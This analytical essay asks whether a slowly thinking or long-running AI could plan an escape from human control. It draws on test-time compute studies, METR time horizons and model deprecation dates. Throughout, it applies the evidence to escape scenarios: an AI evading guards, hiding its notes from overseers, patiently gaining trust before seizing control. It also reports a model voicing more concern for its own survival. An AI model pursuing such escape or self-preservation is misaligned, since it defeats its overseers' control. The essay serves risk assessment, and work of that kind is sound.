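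The table shows the average gain when the budget rose from the highest level evaluators typically use to the study's limit. The last column divides each gain by the number of times the budget doubled, because the budget increases were very different in size.

| Test | Increase in tokens | Gain (percentage points) | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
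| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

TerminalBench looks unresponsive in the third column only because its budget increased so little. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget 625 times larger made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

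McFadyen and colleagues think extra computation helps most where a model can search, use tools and check its own work. A model can run software for breaking into a computer to see whether it works, but it has a much harder time telling whether it has given a patient good advice.

These curves also can't show longer thinking making results worse. McFadyen and colleagues count an attempt as a success once the model submits a right answer, even if it later replaces that answer with a wrong one, so the curves can never fall. When they counted only the first or last answer in the attempts without feedback, success rates were lower on most of the tests, and on HealthBench models often reached a good answer and then abandoned it.

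### Running out of ideas before running out of tokens

A model could fail because its budget is too small or because it has nothing new to try. To avoid endless repetition, McFadyen and colleagues stopped an attempt when a separate model judged that three or more answers in a row were essentially the same. This makes it possible to see which problem was more common.

When models were told whether their answers were right, 30% of attempts on FrontierMath ended in repetition and only 5% ended because the tokens ran out. On SWE-Bench Pro, the figures were 31% and 0.3%. In the attempts that ended in repetition, the models kept submitting the same answer after being told it was wrong, usually with plenty of tokens left. The gap was smaller on TerminalBench, where 21% of attempts ended in repetition and 13% ran out of tokens.

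This is some of the most direct evidence against the idea that a mind only needs more time. It is weaker if the repetition is specific to this setup. The researchers used the same simple instructions for every model, and better ones might have led the models to start again from a different direction. A person who is stuck can also take a walk, read something unrelated or ask a colleague.

Feedback kept some searches going for longer. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit more answers raised their scores by 25 percentage points when they learned whether each answer was right, but by only 9 when they didn't. Part of the larger gain may come from having more guesses. An AI planning an escape would also get such feedback on only some parts of its plan.

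Three of the newer models (GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) also did better on FrontierMath with one long attempt than with ten short ones. McFadyen and colleagues gave the long attempt the whole budget and each short attempt a tenth of it, and counted the ten as a success if any of them was right. This scoring is generous to the short attempts, since it assumes that somebody can pick out the right answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short attempts raised the average success rate from 42% to 61%.

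This supports the theoretical argument that some problems need steps taken in order. A mathematical problem may require a long argument in which each step depends on the last, while an exam question may depend more on happening to recall the right fact.

### Facts that thinking cannot supply

A person can't work out a stranger's birthday by thinking longer. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without letting them look anything up. For most of the models, longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy hardly changed.

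Some models gave more wrong answers when they thought for longer. On one set of questions, GPT-5 mini's rate of wrong answers rose by over 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. The rate for gpt-oss-20b rose by 25 points, and 95% of its new errors were on questions it had declined to answer when it thought less.

Zhao and colleagues read the model's reasoning. In one example, it first suggested that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005". It then made up supporting details and eventually expressed fair confidence in the date, which was wrong.

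Information theory explains why more thinking doesn't help here. Let A be the right answer, M the trained model and Y the answer it gives after thinking. If the model gets no new information from outside, then

I(A; Y) ≤ I(A; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The answer can't reveal more about the fact than the model already contained. This limit applies to arbitrary facts, such as dates and names. It is much less of an obstacle in mathematics, where the answer follows from things the model already knows and the difficulty lies in working it out.

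An escape plan needs both knowledge that can be worked out by reasoning and knowledge that has to be observed. An AI could reason its way to a new method of attack, but it would have to observe which computers a company leaves unguarded at night and what its engineers are like. Thinking faster wouldn't speed up the events it had to observe, and observing them may attract attention. A system that thought for years without checking its conclusions might also become confident in false ones, as gpt-oss-20b did.

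### Tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason. In the simplest task, the model is given two objects, such as an apple and an orange, and asked how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Between the objects and the question, the researchers inserted up to five irrelevant items, either statements about probabilities or pieces of computer code.

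Claude Opus 4 was almost always correct when it reasoned very little, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned longer about the irrelevant statements. When DeepSeek-R1 could choose how long to reason and the question included five irrelevant statements, its shortest responses were correct about 70% of the time and its longest about 30%. The models often considered the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant statements.

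The effect varied by model. OpenAI's o3 was more stable with the probability statements, and it improved with a larger reasoning budget when given the pieces of code. Gema and colleagues also found no such decline on ordinary arithmetic tests, so they had to build special traps to produce it. An AI that had to plan amid mostly irrelevant information might still fall into similar traps.

Their results on logic puzzles show why it is hard to blame the errors on length itself. OpenAI's o3-mini improved when the researchers asked it to think for longer. But when it chose its own length, its longer responses to the same puzzle were less accurate than its shorter ones. A model may write more because it is already confused, in which case the confusion explains both the length and the error.

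The same difficulty affects *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025). The study generated more than 30 billion tokens with eight open models and compared shorter and longer responses to the same problems, taken from mathematics competitions and a graduate-level science test. On easy problems, shorter responses were more accurate for every model. On hard problems, the results varied by model. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 61% in its shorter responses and 48% in its longer ones, while Qwen3-32B's was 22% in its shorter responses and 45% in its longer ones.

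Agarwal and colleagues conclude that models have different reasoning horizons, meaning that only some can stay coherent over a long response. They put three models in the long-horizon group, but the evidence is strong only for Qwen3-32B. Of the other two, GPT-OSS-120B gained five points on hard problems and R1-32B gained one. The researchers suspect that the difference in horizons comes from how developers trained the models, because a common training method is known to favour certain response lengths.

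Gema and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more concern for its own survival when it reasoned for longer. It was answering questions about what it would want, so the results don't show that it would act to protect itself. But they suggest that a system's stated goals may change over a long run, which would make a short test of those goals less reassuring.

### Whether the gains come from time or training

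Most of the models in these experiments are reasoning models. Developers train them on problems with checkable answers and reinforce the reasoning that leads to correct ones. During this training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero began to write longer chains of thought without anyone telling it to, and its results improved. Comparing a reasoning model with an older one that answers immediately therefore doesn't isolate the effect of extra time, because the reasoning model has also learned how to use that time.

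One way to separate the two is to make a model keep reasoning when it is about to stop. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, did this by adding the word "Wait" each time. An earlier group had used the same method on a model called s1 and reported that its performance rose steadily with the length of its reasoning.

Wu found that most of this rise came from the short end of the curve, where the earlier group had cut off the model's reasoning at various lengths. A model does worse when it has to answer before it has finished reasoning, so letting it finish raises the curve. That doesn't show that the model would do better if made to continue past the point where it would normally stop.

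Forced extension itself did very little. Wu gave four other models the 30 problems of a mathematics competition and added "Wait" twice:

| Model | Accuracy at first | After one "Wait" | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.3% | 14.4% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% |
| R1-distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% |

The largest gain, 3.3 percentage points, is one extra problem out of 30. The strongest model in the table kept its original answer about 98% of the time. Other models changed their answers without making progress. Asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, one model first chose 9.11, correctly switched to 9.8 after a "Wait", and went back to 9.11 after a second "Wait".

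Adding a single word is a crude way to make a model think longer, and it is very different from giving a person another year to work on a problem. But this experiment comes closer than most to changing only the thinking time, and the extra time alone had almost no benefit.

AISI also tested the same models with different budgets, and the gains from larger budgets were often large. The models could run programs, see the results and try something else, so they could gain new information during the extra time. They also had software that summarised their earlier work. AISI says it cannot tell precisely how much of the improvement comes from such software and how much from the models.

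Training therefore seems to determine how much a system gains from more time to think. This counts against the idea that an ordinary model could become dangerous simply because someone leaves it running. It counts less against the claim about a human-level AI, since people can work on one project for decades and an AI with human abilities could presumably do the same.

### Weaker models with more time

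If the claim about long thinking is right, a weaker model will match a stronger one when it gets enough extra time. AISI did not set out to test this, but some of its figures on time horizons for hacking tasks allow a rough comparison. A time horizon here is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate.

| | With 2.5 million tokens | With 50 million tokens |
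|---|---|---|
| One recent model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| The strongest models | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |

With 20 times as many tokens, the weaker model could do tasks twice as long as those the strongest models could do on the smaller budget, so extra thinking more than made up for its lower ability.

The results at the two budgets also allow a rough estimate of how many more tokens the weaker model needs to match the strongest ones. Its horizon grew sixfold when its budget grew twentyfold. If the horizon grew smoothly between those points, the model would have needed about six times as many tokens as the strongest models to reach their two-hour horizon. If it kept improving at the same rate beyond them, it would need about 400 million tokens to reach their 14-hour horizon, eight times the largest budget in the comparison.

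At equal budgets, the stronger models stayed ahead, and their lead grew slightly, from three times the weaker model's horizon to three and a half times. A weaker model can therefore catch up only if the stronger one stops or gets less computation. An escaping AI might have that chance if its guards had only weaker tools or gave it little attention. It would be much worse off if they could run a better model for just as long.

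A weaker model may also keep up with a stronger one if it is cheap enough for its owner to buy the extra tokens it needs. *How good is Mythos?*, a newsletter article, compares Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which did about equally well on AISI's hacking tests at the same number of tokens. The article puts GPT-5.5's price per token at a quarter to a fifth of Mythos Preview's, so the same money would buy four to five times as much thinking.

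But on some of the hardest tasks, longer thinking stopped helping some models. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving well before the 100-million-token limit, apparently because the remaining steps were beyond its ability. Mythos Preview also levelled off, but only after completing most of the steps. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in McFadyen and colleagues' study, Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving earlier than their successors, which generally kept improving with larger budgets.

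McFadyen and colleagues also checked which problems each model solved in at least two separate attempts. Newer models solved more of them in all six areas analysed, and the problems that only newer models could solve tended to be harder. On most tests, this wider reach and greater reliability explained more of the progress between generations than using fewer tokens did. If older models had only been slower, the main difference would have been the number of tokens they needed.

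The older models might have done better with different instructions or with budgets above 100 million tokens, the largest tested. Nobody can yet tell from a short run whether a model will keep improving or stall. AISI is working on ways to predict performance at large budgets from tests with smaller budgets.

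## Whether mistakes accumulate over long runs

The longer a system thinks, the more chances it has to make a mistake that ruins its work. Suppose an AI planning an escape misreads a document in its first week and concludes that nobody monitors a certain server. If it never checks, everything it plans around that server over the next year will be worthless. Long thinking therefore helps only if a system rarely makes such mistakes or finds them in time.

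### What a time horizon measures

Most of the evidence comes from METR's time horizons, which work like AISI's for hacking tasks but usually use a success rate of 50% instead of 80%. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR timed human experts on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gave AI models the same tasks. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

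METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, although people often take it to mean how long an AI can work by itself. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon might need only half an hour for a two-hour task. Running for a week on simple jobs does not give an agent a week-long horizon. In METR's example, solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times. A truly long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

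An AI that thinks exactly as fast as a person would need 730 hours, or a month without a break, to do a task that takes a person 730 hours.

### Measurements at the limit of the test

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR estimated the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval is so wide because METR had few tasks that were too hard for the model. METR (2026) reported that only 31 of the 228 tasks in its recently enlarged set would take a person eight hours or more. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set.

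METR's Joel Becker told Timothy B. Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to something like 8 or 20 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) also calculated that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, because METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. Many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it.

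In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment and colleagues that added much longer tasks. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a work week, doubling every 3.6 months. If that continued, the horizon would grow from 40 hours to 730 in about 15 months. But every point on the trend is a new model, so the trend shows that developers are building better models, not that a given model gains from a longer run.

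The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too long or too short by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's.

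### A constant risk of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of why success falls as tasks get longer in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). A long task contains many smaller ones, and failing at any of them ruins the whole. If the risk of failure is the same in every hour of the task, the chance of success is

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

where t is the length of the task in human hours and h is the 50% time horizon. Ord calls h a half-life because success falls in the same way as the amount of a radioactive substance, halving with every additional h hours. With a half-life of 16 hours, the model gives these results:

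| Length of task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 14 minutes | 99% |
| 5 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 18% |
| 160 hours | 0.1% |
| 730 hours | about 2 in 10¹⁴ |

If this is right, a system as capable as Mythos Preview has almost no chance of finishing a month of connected work at human speed. Even with a half-life of 55 hours, the top of METR's interval, its chance would be about 1 in 10,000.

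Ord found that the model fitted METR's early results fairly well, but those results are weak evidence about the ends of the table. METR (2026), written by one of the measure's main developers, estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, nearly all of them free of errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score 99%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

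The prediction for 730 hours is even less certain, because it depends on the shape of the curve far beyond the data. METR normally fits a different curve, which assumes that difficulty rises with the logarithm of task length. A curve of that kind that also gives 80% at about 5 hours and 50% at 16 hours is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/16)^1.22)

At 32 hours it gives a 30% chance of success and Ord's model gives 25%, a difference that a few dozen long tasks could hardly detect. At 730 hours it gives about 0.9%, roughly 500 billion times Ord's figure.

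### Evidence against a constant rate

METR usually runs a model six times on each task. If every attempt had an even chance of success, the model would get the same result all six times on only about 3% of tasks. But GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

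Many of GPT-5's failures therefore happened because the task contained something it could not do, rather than because of a chance error during a long run. On other tasks, it stayed on course every time. Where a system lacks an ability, thinking for longer or running the task again won't help. But a system may be much more reliable on some long projects than its average suggests. If a system had a half-life of 1,000 hours on a third of all projects and no chance on the rest, it would complete 60% of the 730-hour projects in that third, and so 20% of all 730-hour projects.

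Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another departure from a constant rate. Using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models, he estimated from the data, rather than assumed, how a task's difficulty for an AI depends on the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, although a constant hourly risk would make a 30-minute task considerably harder than a 2-minute one. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time, so it increased much more between 30 minutes and 5 hours than between 3 and 30 minutes, though both are tenfold increases in time.

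Agents have also finished jobs that Ord's model would make almost impossible. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours. If that is its half-life in Ord's model, its chance of completing four 40-hour weeks of work would be about 1 in 10,000. But Cotra points out that agents had by then written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) and ported a very large game. Each of these jobs would take a person many weeks or months. The results were imperfect, and people are more likely to publicise a success than a failure. The jobs were also all very precisely specified, so the agents could tell when part of their work was wrong.

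The failure rate might also fall as a run goes on. An agent that misunderstands its instructions will often do so at the start, so one that has worked correctly for 100 hours has probably understood them. Projects beyond a certain length may also require few new skills. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests that people more likely reach this point at tasks of about a few months than at a day or a week. An AI that had reached it could take on much longer projects. He did not expect this to speed up progress greatly before AIs could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability.

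METR says there is a good argument that an AGI would have an infinite time horizon, but little data on how time horizons would approach infinity. In one forecasting model, changing a single assumption about that approach moves the predicted arrival of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

### Catching mistakes and going back

Ord's formula has no term for repairing a mistake. In practice, an agent can run a test, see that something is broken and fix it, so only the mistakes that escape its checks ruin the task. If checks catch 90% of the mistakes that would otherwise be fatal, the rate of failure falls to a tenth and the half-life becomes ten times as long:

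| Fatal mistakes caught and repaired | Half-life | Chance of finishing a 730-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 hours | 2 in 10¹⁴ |
| 90% | 160 hours | 4% |
| 99% | 1,600 hours | 73% |
| 99.9% | 16,000 hours | 97% |

An agent can also save its work at regular points and return to the last good version after a failure. Suppose it divides the 730 hours into 8-hour pieces and has a perfect test for each. Its chance of completing a piece is 2^(−8/16), or 71%, so it needs 1.41 attempts per piece on average. The whole project would take about 1,030 hours and would almost certainly succeed. Without saved versions, the agent would have to restart the project after each failure and would need about 50 trillion attempts on average.

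These figures show how much depends on the tests. An agent writing a program can often write its own tests and run them thousands of times. But a large project may not divide into pieces that the agent can test separately, since each piece can be correct while the overall design is wrong. Stroebl and colleagues' work on faulty checks suggests that an agent can keep approving the same bad assumption, in which case returning to a saved version that already contains it won't help.

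Some steps in an escape can't be undone. If the AI attacks a real server and sets off an alarm, the guards will still know about the attack after it restores its files.

### Long work without a clear test

Models do much worse on tasks whose results can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks from METR's November update that required judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the same month, Hong tried six models on real work at Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

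Horizons also vary by subject. METR found that they were about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that required using a computer by looking at the screen. A long plan that needs several skills may fail at the one the system is worst at.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmark figures greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real jobs. He converted the overall benchmark scores of OpenAI's and Google's models into 80% time horizons and compared these with data on research work inside the two companies. The converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. From his numbers, OpenAI's internal horizon works out to only about 12 minutes.

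If Naam is right, even a day of real research would be far too long for these models to do reliably alone. But converting a general score into a horizon adds errors. Naam also responds to the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. If a fifth of them were, no model could reach 80% on tasks of any length. His comparison therefore supports the claim that real work is harder than benchmark work more strongly than it supports any estimate of how much harder.

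### Memory and learning over months

A person who spends a year on a project learns many things that they never write down. A language model's weights generally don't change while it works, so whatever it learns during a task has to fit in its context window or in notes that it can read later.

Each time the window fills up and the agent summarises its older text, some details disappear. For example, a run of 50 million tokens with a window of one million needs about 50 summaries. If a detail has a 95% chance of surviving each one, it has only an 8% chance of surviving them all:

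0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

If each summary has a 99% chance of preserving a detail, the detail has about a 60% chance of surviving 50 summaries. The agent can avoid this loss by keeping the full text on a disk, which has ample space, but it then has to recognise that an old note matters and find it among millions of words. For example, if the reason for rejecting a plan in March is no longer in the model's context, the model may not search for it in September.

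Dividing the work among several agents causes a related problem. Someone who writes one part of a large program also learns how the rest works, and perhaps why the design will cause trouble later. If a separate agent writes that part and then stops, the code remains but most of this understanding is lost.

Cotra and Greenblatt both observed that AI systems are weaker at learning over long periods than at solving short problems. Greenblatt thinks the systems partly make up for this with very broad knowledge and with methods learned in training, which are effective on familiar kinds of work. On an unfamiliar project, they would have to learn more as they went.

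Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that models have had almost no practice, since the tasks they train on are much shorter than a month. A person who had done only 8-hour school projects might also struggle with a year-long one. Others think such a person would struggle at first but work out how to do it, because people learn from far fewer examples than models do. More practice would help under either explanation, but it is slow to get, because a month-long training task provides only one yes or no per month if the developer only tells the model whether it succeeded.

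Advocates of long thinking imagine a mind that accumulates knowledge for decades, as a scientist does. A system that cannot learn much during its run would be more like a series of capable newcomers, each starting from the previous one's notes. The browser and compiler projects show that good notes and tests can be enough when the work is on a well-defined product and would take people weeks or months. There is no similar example for years of open-ended work.

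### How people keep long projects on course

People also make mistakes on long projects, and they usually rely on colleagues, managers and customers to catch some of them. METR's tasks don't include this kind of feedback because each is self-contained, while most work that takes people months involves other people. In its list of limitations, METR therefore questions what a three-year horizon would mean. It could mean that an AI can replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can manage with no feedback, and METR has no tasks that distinguish the two.

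Ord noticed that human success in METR's data seemed to fall more slowly with task length than his formula predicts, perhaps because people are better at correcting their mistakes. The comparison is weak, since the people METR hired often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

The mathematician Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years, mostly in secret, which is unusually close to long thinking by a lone mind. He had nearly all of the proof when he announced it in 1993, but a reviewer then found a serious gap that he had missed. Repairing it took about another year and the help of his former student Richard Taylor.

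An AI planning an escape would have trouble getting help to find mistakes in its plan. It could ask another copy of itself, but a copy with the same training might miss the same mistakes. A different model or a person would be more likely to find them, but also more likely to report the plan.

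## Whether a slow thinker would have enough time

An AI that took seven years to plan its escape from a data centre would have to keep revising the plan, because the owners would install new hardware, update the software and hire different staff in that time. Wiles didn't have this problem during the seven years he spent on Fermat's Last Theorem, because the theorem stayed the same.

### A year inside for every day outside

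In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, Gwern borrows a chamber from the Japanese cartoon series *Dragon Ball Z*. Its door opens once a day, and a year passes inside between openings, so the people in it live 365 times faster than everyone else.

Gwern could find few uses for the chamber. Someone who studies in it for a year still grows a year older, and could have learned as much outside in more comfort. Nothing can go in or out until the door opens, so they have to bring a year's food. If a researcher's hard drive breaks, or they need an answer from a colleague, the project may stall for the rest of the year. Nobody outside can point out mistakes either, so a group may follow a bad idea for months. The chamber would mainly help people in a race who can bring everything they need, such as a hedge fund's analysts who want to do a year of research overnight.

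Gwern then considers a brain emulation, a program that reproduces a human brain, running 365 times faster than a person. It avoids most of these drawbacks. It can use the internet, and although a page that loads in one second will seem to take six minutes, it can work on something else while it waits. Power stations and chip factories outside keep it supplied. It also doesn't age, so it would have time to earn a dozen doctorates.

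An AI that thinks at human speed would share these advantages, but like an ageless researcher working outside the chamber, it would get no more thinking time than anyone else in the same period. The chamber was useful mainly for winning races, and an AI that people are trying to control is in a race with them.

### The parts of a project that have to wait

Even a very fast thinker has to wait for some things. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the effect on the whole project. If a fraction w of the time goes on waiting for the world, and the rest is thinking that a system can do s times faster, the project speeds up by a factor of

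1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

Suppose a project takes ten years at human speed, of which two are spent waiting. Thinking 100 times faster reduces the other eight years to about a month, but the two years of waiting remain. The whole project is only about 4.8 times faster:

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/100) ≈ 4.8

No amount of extra speed could make it more than five times faster.

How much of a project's time goes to waiting depends on the field. Drug trials need patients and time for the drug to work, and animal studies need live animals. Gwern notes that even a review of published research can stall because the reviewer often has to ask other researchers for missing figures. Programmers can write software quickly, but they still have to test it in real conditions and get it to customers. Pure mathematics and some stock-market research involve almost no waiting.

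Amdahl's law also helps the case for slow thinkers, because it shrinks the advantage of fast ones. If 80% of the time an escape took were spent waiting, perhaps for an engineer to make a mistake, thinking 100 times faster would speed up the whole escape by only about 25%.

### The chance of an interruption

Waiting is also dangerous, because something may end the project before it is finished. Suppose a project needs 100 years of thinking at human speed, and each month there is a 5% chance that a shutdown, a discovery or a change of hardware ends it. The chance of lasting m months is 0.95ᵐ. The numbers in this table are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real risk:

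| Speed (human = 1) | Time if all of it is thinking | Chance of finishing | Time if 20 of the 100 years are waiting | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 year | 0.54 | 20.8 years | 3 in a million |
| 10 | 10 years | 0.002 | 28 years | 3 in 100 million |
| 1 | 100 years | 2 in 10²⁷ | 100 years | 2 in 10²⁷ |

Speed therefore matters even if every system would eventually reach the same ideas. To have a 50% chance of finishing, the human-speed system would need a monthly risk of interruption of about 0.06%, or one interruption every 144 years on average. A fast system loses most of its advantage if its plan involves long waits, as the last two columns show.

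These results assume that the monthly risk is the same at every speed, but a slower system does less computation per hour and may attract less attention. If the risk were proportional to speed, a 5% monthly risk at 100 times human speed would become 0.05% at human speed, and the human-speed system would have a 55% chance of finishing, practically the same as the fast one. Proportional risk is plausible in some cases, such as someone noticing a large computing bill, but much less plausible for hardware replacements, which owners schedule for their own reasons.

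An interruption also doesn't have to destroy the work. Customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 for a time in 2026 and later got it back, according to the announcements on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. An agent with good notes could have continued where it stopped. But notes about an escape would be risky for the agent, since someone could find them during the break and learn the plan.

### How fast present systems think

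*The Problem*, the essay on AI's dangers, expects AI to think very fast partly because transistors switch millions of times faster than neurons fire. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in the post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that this comparison is misleading. A chip may tick a billion times a second, but a large matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a language model, takes about 100 microseconds if the chip is to be used efficiently. A typical model needed about 200 of these in a row for each token:

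200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second

A chip can serve many users at once, but each line of thought still gets only about 50 tokens a second.

Recent models are close to that figure. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 45 tokens per second on its highest effort setting. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news article, reports 52.8 for Claude Opus 5. Erdil took 50 tokens a second to be about 20 words and compared that with a fast typist's one word a second, which makes the model 20 times faster. GPT-6 Astra is 13.5 times faster than a person under Yudkowsky and Soares's assumption of 200 words of human thought a minute, with one word per token.

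At 13.5 times human speed, the 100-year project would take 7.4 years. With a 5% monthly risk of interruption, it would have about a 1% chance of finishing.

Writing speed is only a rough guide to how fast a system solves problems, because a model may need many more words than a person. Researchers at MIT's McGovern Institute found that the kinds of problems that take people longest also require the most processing from reasoning models. In conversation, models have been slower than people. *Ultra Instinct* (2025) puts language models at one or two reactions per second and natural human conversation at five to ten. An AI might therefore plan a conversation with an engineer much faster than a person could, but reply with awkward delays during it.

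### Whether better thinking is slower

Larger models tend to be more capable, but they also take longer over each token. They have more layers to work through, and the chips that share the work lose time exchanging results. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, found that the top speed of a dense model, one that uses all its parameters (its adjustable numbers) for every token, falls roughly with the square root of their number:

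speed ∝ 1/√N

If a model with 8 billion parameters generates 400 tokens per second, this rule predicts 135 for a model with 70 billion and 56 for one with 405 billion. Companies were achieving speeds close to these predictions. A model 100 times larger would be ten times slower. Each new generation of Nvidia chips had raised speed by about 25% at the same cost per token, so it would take about ten generations to regain the lost speed.

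A single model can also trade speed for quality. On its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra scores 57 on Artificial Analysis's index and takes 19.2 minutes per task. One setting lower, it scores 55 and takes 9.4 minutes, about half as long.

According to Erdil's post, chess programs on ordinary computers in 1997 could match the best human players only if they had orders of magnitude longer to think. This supports the claim that more time can make up for weaker thinking, but in a tournament such a program would have run out of time and lost. An escaping AI has no set time limit, but its guards can act at any moment.

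However, better models are not always slower. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a test of computer use at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Some models avoid part of Erdil's trade-off by using only some of their parameters for each token. Anthropic also sells a fast mode that runs Claude Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times faster at double the price, and says that quality does not change because the mode uses the same model.

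Special hardware can make models much faster. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, Gwern mentions a system from the chip company Cerebras that produced 1,500 tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter model. He lists ten ways to reduce delays further, including shorter reasoning, better cooling and chips built around one particular model. He also notes that speed can partly replace intelligence in a contest. For instance, a crude robot hand with a fast camera can always win at rock-paper-scissors by seeing its opponent's move and quickly countering it.

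With technology like today's, an AI would probably be a truly slow thinker only if people deliberately slowed AI hardware, as some proposals recommend, or if it escaped and had to run on poor hardware.

### An AI that can afford to wait

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks patience could be an advantage. In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, he describes a hostile AI that might live indefinitely and so have little reason to hurry. It would spend years gaining people's trust and becoming part of power grids, financial systems, hospitals and supply chains. By the time it acted, people would depend on it too much to resist.

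In this scenario, calendar time helps the AI because people make themselves more dependent on it as time passes. The same is true in Sotala's scenarios, where people gradually lose the ability to do without AI. Yampolskiy is writing about a highly advanced system, but waiting for people to hand over control requires patience more than great intelligence. The AI might not need to think much while it waits.

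An AI that waits may be replaced before it can benefit. People could become completely dependent on AI while replacing each particular system every year or two. A system that had spent a year earning their trust would then lose its position to its successor, which might have different goals.

### How long models stay in service

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page and OpenAI's list of shutdown dates show how often this happens. The dates below are for the services that software developers use:

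| Model | In service from | Shut down | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 (planned) | 16 |
| o3 | April 2025 | December 2026 (planned) | 20 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | August 2024 | January 2027 (planned) | 29 |

Consumer products can change even faster. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT in March 2026, about four months after its release, though developers could still use it.

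Sixteen months of nonstop thinking at human speed is about 11,700 hours, or six working years. At that speed, the owners might replace the model six times before it had done a career's worth of thinking. At 13.5 times human speed, sixteen months amounts to 79 working years, or almost two careers. Replacement is therefore a serious obstacle for a model that thinks at human speed, but a much smaller one for a system as fast as today's.

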